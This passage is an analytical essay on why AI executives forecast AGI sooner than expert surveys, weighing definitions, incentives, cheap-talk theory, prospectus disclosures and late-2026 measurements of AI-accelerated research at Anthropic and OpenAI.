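| If "two to three years" is his | LEAP experts' equivalent | Gap | Gap after removing five years for cost and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| median | 2050 | 21 years | 16 years |
| most likely date | about 2038 | 9 years | 4 years |
| 10% date ("as early as") | about 2035 | 6 years | 1 year |

(The last two dates come from the lognormal curve that roughly fits the panel's answers. All three assume that AGI arrives this century, and dropping that assumption moves the panel's median to about 2057.)

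So anywhere from a quarter of the gap to nearly all of it might disappear. Most of that uncertainty would be resolved if Hassabis gave his probability of AGI by the end of 2029. He said he *expects* AGI by then, which sounds more like the first or second row than the third.

Definitions also seem to affect forecasts less among people who think AGI is close. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters were far more doubtful about AI that could replace human labour than about a system that passes four tests. For Metaculus users, a harder definition adds only about three years. Hassabis sets a much harder test than Altman, but their dates are about a year apart.

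This makes sense if AI speeds up its own development, because every later milestone then follows soon after the first. It also limits how much of the gap definitions can explain. An executive who adopted LEAP's definition would probably move his date by a few years rather than twenty.

### When everyone answers the same question

People disagree widely even when they read the same wording. Of the researchers who gave dates for HLMI in 2023, about 15% saw at least a 50% chance of it by 2030, in agreement with the company heads. About another 15% thought it would take at least 50 years to reach a 50% chance.

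Respondents may have pictured different things when they read "every task", but people also disagree when the question is more concrete. In a 2025 LEAP survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. What counts as solving a famous problem is much less open to dispute than what counts as AGI.

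Wording effects this large weaken the researchers' dates as evidence against the executives. If asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the answer by 69 years, a date 19 years later than the executives' can't show that the executives are wrong. Sarma and colleagues give another reason for doubt, citing a finding from limited data that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The 2023 date for HLMI and the LEAP experts' date for AGI fit this pattern, since both were 24 years away. But the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 gave 45 and 37 years, so the tendency can't be universal.

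Changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because a bias in the wording affects both rounds and mostly cancels out. The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and both shifts were statistically significant among people who gave dates. Even the longer of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023 (34 years) was shorter than the combined forecast in 2022 (37 years).

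Nobody has run the same experiments on company heads, who choose their own wording. Asking for a probability instead of a date doubled the researchers' expected wait for HLMI. If it also doubled Hassabis's expected wait, from two to three years to four to six, his forecast would move to between late 2030 and late 2032.

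## Incentives and selection: theory and observed behaviour

Differences in definition and percentile explain only part of the gap between Hassabis and the LEAP experts, leaving between one and 16 years unexplained. Many people attribute the rest to incentives, since company heads profit when others think AGI is near.

### How an early date can pay

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion if AGI stays distant and $2 trillion if the company builds it within five years. Investors who give the second outcome a 10% chance should value the company at $290 billion. If an interview persuades them that the chance is 20%, their valuation rises to $480 billion, even though the company has built nothing new.

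Early dates also help with hiring, because researchers who expect AGI soon will want to work where it happens and will accept shares as part of their pay. Early dates get officials' attention too. Anthropic made its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 in a submission that urged the US government to tighten export controls on chips.

Incentives can make executives' forecasts earlier even when the executives are honest. The most likely date in a forecast can fall years before the average one, and an executive could truthfully give either. Executives with something to sell will tend to pick the earlier date, perhaps without noticing that they had a choice.

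Not all the incentives favour early dates, though. An early date can alarm regulators, and it gives critics a prediction to check. Company heads also disagree more than a shared motive would predict. For example, Sutskever also has a company to fund, but his range extends to 2045.

### Who joins and who leaves

Selection alone could produce early dates, even if executives had no motive to exaggerate and joining an AGI company changed nobody's mind. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 15% of the researchers who gave dates put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2030 at 50% or more. If such people were six times as likely as their colleagues to join an AGI company, they would make up just over half of its staff, and the company's median date would be 2030 or earlier.

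Shane Legg is probably the clearest example of selection, in which people who already expect AGI soon go on to lead AI companies. He settled on about 2028 when DeepMind was a tiny start-up and has kept to that date while investment in AGI has grown enormously. This fits selection much better than it fits a date chosen to please investors.

The LEAP results suggest that selection into the industry as a whole is weak, because industry staff gave forecasts close to those of other experts. Selection into the top jobs at a few leading companies could still be strong.

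Departures also change the mix of views inside the labs. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the AI industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10% (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026)). If people who leave over risk tend to expect powerful AI soon, their departures make the average forecast among remaining staff slightly later. Departures by sceptics, such as LeCun's from Meta, have the opposite effect.

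### What costless talk can convey

An executive loses almost nothing by giving an interview, and nobody can check on the day whether he believes what he says. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from them. In its model, a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The speaker would like a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the listener.

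Suppose the nearness of AGI is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means AGI is 40 years away and 1 means it arrives today, and every value is equally likely. The listener wants to act on the true value, but the speaker wants the listener to act as though it were 0.05 higher. The speaker's bias is then two years.

Exact dates can't stay credible when a speaker wants listeners to expect AGI sooner than the speaker does. If listeners believed them, a speaker who expected AGI in ten years would say eight. Listeners would learn to add two years, so the speaker would say six, and so on. Vague messages can stay credible, because switching to the next earlier one would make listeners expect AGI even sooner than the speaker wants. The most informative outcome has three such messages.

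| Message | True nearness | Years until AGI | Listener's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is far off" | 0 to 0.13 | 35 to 40 | 37 years |
| "It is some way off" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 21 to 35 | 28 years |
| "It is near" | 0.47 to 1 | 0 to 21 | 11 years |

A speaker who knows that AGI is 36 years away would like listeners to act as though it were 34. If he says "far off", they assume 37 years, three more than he wants. If he says "some way off", they assume 28, six fewer than he wants, so he does best by truthfully saying "far off". The boundaries between intervals fall where a speaker would be indifferent between two neighbouring messages. With this bias, each interval has to be 0.2 wider than the one below it, so no more than three fit between 0 and 1.

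"It is near" is the vaguest message, covering more than half of the possibilities. Its vagueness hurts both listeners and an executive who knows that AGI is three years away. Nothing he says would distinguish him from someone who thinks it is 20 years away, so listeners will assume 11 years. To do better, he would have to show them evidence.

When the bias is small, the listener still learns a good deal from the three messages, which remove about 80% of the uncertainty, measured as variance. With a bias of four years, only two messages remain credible, and "near" means anything up to 28 years. With a bias of ten years or more, the listener learns nothing.

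The message that covers the narrowest range is the one the speaker would rather not send, which is why statements against interest deserve extra weight. A person who gains from early dates has little reason to say "far off" unless he believes it. Applying this rule requires knowing which way the speaker leans. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) works through a version in which the listener wants to go further than the speaker would like, and the intervals get narrower towards the top instead of wider. An executive whose main worry was regulation would be in that position, so his "near" would deserve extra weight.

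The intervals shouldn't be taken literally, because real executives are not much like the speaker in the model. They don't know when AGI will arrive, they address investors, recruits and regulators at once, and they give interviews year after year.

A biased claim can still be true. Suppose an executive would say "AGI by 2030" with 95% probability if it were coming by then, and with 80% probability if it weren't. Someone who gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance before hearing him should now give it about 23%. His statement is weak evidence for an early date, so critics are mistaken if they date AGI later because executives have a motive to say it is near.

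### What professional forecasters do

Economists have found that many professional forecasters have reasons to misreport what they expect, even when they have no product to sell. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modelled forecasters whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong. In the model, forecasters with identical information give different predictions. The economists then looked at twenty years of US output forecasts and found that forecasters in the industries that stood to gain most from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus, as the model predicts.

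The same logic applies to AGI dates. A forecaster might give 2035 a 10% chance and 2029 a 5% chance, when ten rivals have already picked 2035 and nobody has picked 2029. If everyone who names the right year shares the credit equally, naming 2035 earns her an expected 0.9% of it (10% divided by 11), and naming 2029 earns her 5%. Her expected credit is therefore more than five times higher if she names 2029, although she thinks that year is half as likely.

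A forecaster who wants attention may therefore give an earlier or later date than she expects, depending on which end of the range has fewer forecasts. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that if the audience takes forecasts to be honest, a forecaster who mainly wants to look competent will instead shade hers towards what everyone already expects, because an unusual forecast is more likely to look like incompetence. Company heads probably resemble the first forecaster and academics the second, in which case their stated dates would be further apart than the dates they actually expect.

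### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed. MacKenzie (1998), who had studied how engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles, describes a fuller pattern in *The Certainty Trough*. Managers and users committed to a programme are the most certain. The people who build the system are less certain, as are outsiders who distrust it or prefer a rival technology. The committed managers and users therefore form the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

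A chief executive seems to belong in the trough, since he hears about results from his researchers and has committed his company to them. Musk's "100%" fits this well.

Amodei and Hassabis fit less well, because both were researchers and still follow the technical work. Few people have tested the idea on AI timelines. It predicts that company researchers will be less certain than their executives, but LEAP has no comparable answers from executives. The idea is also about certainty, not dates. An engineer who knows a model's weaknesses well might still have a median of 2029, with a range from 2027 to 2060.

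### What a securities filing adds

The obvious remedy for cheap talk is to look at statements that could have a downside for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this case, which lies between cheap talk and disclosure where people can withhold facts but can't lie about them. It shows that speakers still inflate their claims when lying has a downside, and that those at the top of the scale all make the same claim. The size of the downside determines how much the listener learns.

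Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. US law makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions in a prospectus, so a statement there carries more weight than the same statement in a podcast. For now, prospectuses allow only a limited comparison between companies. Musk's SpaceX went public in June, and investors expect OpenAI's offering next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

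Anthropic's leaders give dates in interviews. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in May that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). The same idea appears in Anthropic's S-1, the filing for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or AI that improves itself, as the core of the business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. His ten main takeaways don't include a date for it.

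The absence of a date for transformative AI from a company's IPO prospectus is weak evidence of what its chief executive believes. US companies normally have some legal protection when a forecast turns out wrong, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings, so lawyers have good reason to remove a date even if the chief executive sincerely believes it.

Statements about the present are more useful. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". Shareholders could sue if that were false, so it is good evidence that research automation has begun, though someone who expects AGI in 2050 could also accept it.

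The warnings are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic writes that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a section on risks that fills about 94 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing. But a company can be held liable for leaving a risk out and has almost nothing to lose by including one, so a warning shows only that the lawyers didn't think the risk was negligible.

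Mills calls the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus the wildest in the history of public offerings, while Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays it. Both can be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

### Calls for a slowdown

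In June, days after confidentially submitting its draft prospectus, Anthropic appeared to argue against its own interest. Fortune (2026) reported that the company, while preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a milder suggestion that the world might benefit from a slowdown if global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it.

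An offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until everyone else agrees, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone. Critics also accuse the company of "doom marketing", in which warning about a product also advertises how powerful it is. The offer is therefore weak evidence of what the company believes. Coxon gave up his job when he resigned, which is better evidence that he meant what he said, but he was talking about danger, not about when transformative AI will arrive.

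### Spending and investor projections

Companies also reveal something about their beliefs through their spending. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. A filing of 2 November put the company's total future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion.

Mowshowitz's figure is about six times the $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand, and about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage quickly. Missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other debts.

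A leader who privately expected AI to stall would be taking an enormous risk by signing those contracts, so the signatures are decent evidence against the most cynical view, that executives don't believe in their own technology. But they are weak evidence of whether a leader expects AGI in 2029 or only very good products by then. Suppose 90% of leaders who expect AGI would sign, and 60% of those who expect only good products. An observer who initially thought the two beliefs equally likely should then put the chance that a signer expects AGI at 60%. The money is also mostly other people's, so executives don't bear the whole loss if they are wrong.

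Anthropic's mistakes may be better evidence of its beliefs than the totals are. The company acknowledges that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. Early in 2025, when it was predicting Nobel-level AI by early 2027, it was reportedly projecting revenue of up to $34.5 billion for 2027. Its annualized revenue is already nearly twice that. Its plans were therefore more cautious than both its public statements and what events required.

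The people who did the planning may not have believed the date, but someone who did might have planned the same way, because buying too much computing power can bankrupt the company, while buying too little loses some sales. Investors may also dismiss an extremely high revenue forecast.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For years, the terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on AGI. Under the original arrangement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by disputing it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This definition differs greatly from anything executives say in interviews and is much easier to check.

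In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft and OpenAI evidently both thought the possibility of AGI before 2030 was worth bargaining over, and Microsoft knew more about OpenAI's work than most outsiders did. But people insure against unlikely events when the stakes are high. If AGI would move $100 billion from one company to the other, a 5% chance of it is worth $5 billion, which is enough to justify negotiating over it.

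### Private emails

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of the founders' early correspondence. In July 2017 his colleagues wrote to him that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. They said finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. That put AGI at about 2023 to 2025, earlier than almost anything OpenAI's leaders were telling the public at the time.

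The email is evidence against the idea that executives give early dates just to impress outsiders. But it isn't clear evidence of private belief, because Musk was OpenAI's main backer and the founders were discussing how to raise far more money. A date in a diary, or in a message between two engineers who wanted nothing from each other, would be better evidence.

### What outsiders gain from their dates

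Independent forecasters have incentives too, and critics of the companies seldom examine them as closely.

Academics have reason to be cautious about predicting early dates. A professor who predicts that transformative AI will arrive in 2029 may look foolish in 2030, but she will probably have retired before anyone can check a prediction of 2060. Many of her colleagues also dislike hype. In the survey by O'Donovan's team, 5.1% of researchers named hype as their main worry about AI, more than the 3% who named existential risk. A researcher with such colleagues might not tell them that she expects an early date. Officials who need many governments to accept a report have a similar reason to leave probabilities out.

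Other communities reward early dates. Organisations that work on AI risk can raise money and recruit more easily if the danger seems close, and *AI 2027* brought its writers far more attention than a scenario called "AI 2047" would have. O'Donovan's team similarly objects that the organisation behind the AI Impacts surveys focuses on existential risk. But the first two of those surveys gave dates around 2060, and a group shaping its results to seem urgent would be unlikely to publish dates that late.

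Kokotajlo has given stronger evidence of sincerity than most people in this debate. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep his shares.) His refusal shows that he meant what he said about the company's conduct and makes it unlikely that he chooses his forecast dates for money, but it doesn't make those dates more accurate.

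The LEAP panel's date of 2050 is harder to explain by incentives to predict early or late. Panellists earn the same fee whatever they answer, and a group median doesn't make any individual look foolish or prescient. But the fee doesn't reward careful thought either, and some panellists may have spent only a few minutes on the question.

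## Measurements from inside the companies: is there private information?

Company heads may give earlier dates because they have seen things that outsiders haven't. This became testable in the autumn of 2026, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released more about their internal progress than before. If private information explains the gap, outsiders who see some of it should move their dates closer to the executives'.

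The test is imperfect because the companies chose what to release. New models also came out in the same months, so outsiders who changed their forecasts might have done so anyway.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got the closest look. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

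In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

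The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

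In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, overall work would be only about twice as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. METR also found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

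In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence of how much risk automated research posed. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still called the risk from Anthropic's July models low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. Either better models or better access could explain the change in METR's view.

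### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

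So private information exists, and two versions of Anthropic's August risk report give some idea of how much it differs from what the public knew. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

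An outsider who read "not yet by a factor of 2" as 1.5 would have substantially underestimated progress, by about half a year for every year that passed, while one who read it as 1.9 would have been almost exactly right.

The steeper trend was public too. Anthropic reported in April, when it released Claude Mythos Preview, that its models' scores had been rising about 1.86 times as fast since Claude Opus 4.5 as before it. METR's figure of 1.9 is nearly the same. Access to later, unreleased models mainly helped METR judge whether the change was lasting or a single jump.

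METR also gave AI most of the credit, which outsiders had been reluctant to do. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had judged from the public evidence that AI probably wasn't raising researchers' productivity enough to explain Mythos Preview.

### From "twice as fast" to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution from the rest and estimated it at 1.7 times the historical pace, roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74).

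They then checked this against the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Even with the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, the August version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group therefore kept only the simulated futures in which that speed-up occurred. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that rules out many of the futures with the fastest growth.

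The group also tried simpler methods that don't rely on the full model.

| What the group extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |

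All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo saw only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's dates were later still.

This is the clearest case of outsiders changing their forecasts when they learned more about a company's internal progress. Their forecasts are now earlier than those of some executives, such as Demis Hassabis, who doesn't expect AGI until late 2028 at the earliest.

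The weakest step is treating 1.7 as a measurement, because it combines an uncertain estimate of the overall speed-up with a guess about AI's share. Modest changes to either make a large difference.

| Overall speed-up | AI's contribution at an 80% share | At a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

In the first row, AI's contribution is about what the group assumes it was in May, so the group would have little reason to change its view. If a result had less than a 4% chance under the model, there is also reason to doubt the result as well as the model. The group looked for errors in the model but couldn't settle on one.

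In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's report shifted many other people towards earlier dates. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. But nobody has surveyed a broad panel since, so it's hard to tell whether the news changed the forecasts of anyone who wasn't already expecting AI to automate AI research.

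### Whether AI caused the speed-up

A rival explanation needs no private information. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still running in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning, had just appeared. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's speedup may be the same improvement arriving later.

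If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI should arguably have sped up a second time, because its researchers use AI agents heavily too. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined fits this objection fairly well.

METR says other causes may have contributed to the faster trend in late 2025, but attributes most of it to AI by October 2026. For the trend to stay at about twice the old rate throughout, the other causes must have faded as AI's help grew. That is possible, and METR saw evidence that it can't publish, but the timing would be a bit of a coincidence.

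The published scores are also consistent with a smaller lasting speedup. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a one-off jump for the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.5, rather than 1.7.

### How well AI does OpenAI's research

OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November. They cover tasks that researchers actually delegated to AI agents, and a task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of the table give the success rates reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two come from fitting an S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses to those rates.

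| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take people 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take people 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length of task completed 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

AI's time horizon doubled about every five months by the 50% measure but barely changed by the 80% measure. Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

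In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Yet researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor judgement. They said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

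OpenAI had cautioned in September that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as measures like these (OpenAI). Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

### Naam's case for slower progress

The writer Ramez Naam read the same disclosures as the AI Futures Project and drew the opposite conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 21 November 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate what horizons METR's benchmark would show for them. At 80% success, his estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

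His method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark design, because a test that a computer can grade needs tasks with clear answers, and real research has fewer of those.

Naam takes up three objections in an addendum. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. This is a fair objection, because he has to convert index scores into hours, and the conversion is least certain for the newest models. METR has the same difficulty with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast in public models but are getting harder to measure.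 A conversion error could shrink the ratio considerably, but only an enormous error would remove it.

Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong. If a quarter were impossible, no agent could succeed on 80% of the tasks. Counting only the other three-quarters would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon for October from 16 minutes to nearly an hour. Impossible tasks would also help explain why the 50% horizon grew so much faster than the 80% one. This objection seems strong, although nobody has published the share of tasks that are impossible.

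The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has, and he calls its redactions irresponsible. The closest Anthropic data is in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

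A lead for Anthropic is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if time horizons doubled every three months, Anthropic would have to be 15 months ahead of OpenAI to account for all of it.

By the same arithmetic, if Naam is right about the level of ability but horizons keep doubling every three to five months, forecasts based on benchmarks are about one to two years too early. If reliable performance improves as slowly as the 80% row suggests, doubling about every 19 months, those forecasts are about eight years too early. More months of OpenAI's data would help a lot to show which case is right.

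### Pretraining loss

OpenAI also released pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, data that outsiders almost never see. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better.

In METR's analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Loss falls further in nine months at the new rate than in five years at the old one. The ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

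In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks that mostly public information explains this apparently strong private evidence for early dates. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a model, codenamed Spud, that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together at once. On this reading, the company caught up after a delay, and the slope should flatten once it has used up the backlog.

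Anthropic's figures of 4 December give another reason for caution. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve problems and write code. The comparison in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows how much this can matter.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
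| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower in capability. Ranking the models by loss alone would have put them in the wrong order.

Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies test on different text, so only the slopes are comparable. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, and that getting better at this could raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

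Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI still thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly from AI itself, could come as early as 2027 (Lorica 2026, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The loss record alone doesn't establish that such a burst is coming, but he may know of promising work that the record doesn't show.

### How many months ahead insiders see

An employee who knows how the next model is doing during training probably learns about progress about three to six months before the public does. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Knowing which research ideas are working might add a few more months to that lead.

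That is a big advantage for predicting 2027 but a small one for predicting 2036. Suppose AGI needs about ten more years of progress, and each year's progress is equally uncertain and independent of the rest. Seeing the first six months early removes one-twentieth of the variance, which narrows the range of likely dates by less than 3%.

The advantage is much larger if the news is about a lasting change of pace. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects AGI in 2050. If she learned only that a company had made one extra year of progress, she would move her forecast to 2049, but if she became convinced that all progress towards AGI had permanently doubled in speed, she would halve her wait and move it to about 2038.

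Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a year is a small part of the time until 2050, and many of the occupations that AGI must master under LEAP's definition have few well-specified tasks.

Private information about the speed-up also can't explain why executives chose their dates. METR places the acceleration after October 2025, but Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had given their dates by early 2025, and Shane Legg had given his many years before. They may have known other things then, such as how well reasoning models worked before the public could use them. But the public learned about those models soon afterwards, and most outsiders kept their later dates.

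Private information might account for a year or two of disagreement about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, roughly as much as the AI Futures Project moved its forecast. A six-month head start probably explains about one of the 21 years between Hassabis's forecast and that of the LEAP experts, even if AI is now progressing twice as fast as before. It could explain more if insiders had good evidence that the faster pace would last for decades. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together.

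## Predictions that have come due: who was closer

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Anthropic's forecast window for powerful AI runs until early 2027, Hassabis's earliest date is late 2028, and the LEAP experts' median is 2050. The best evidence of who forecasts AI well is therefore how accurate people were on smaller questions, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and progress in mathematics.

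### Eighteen months of forecasts

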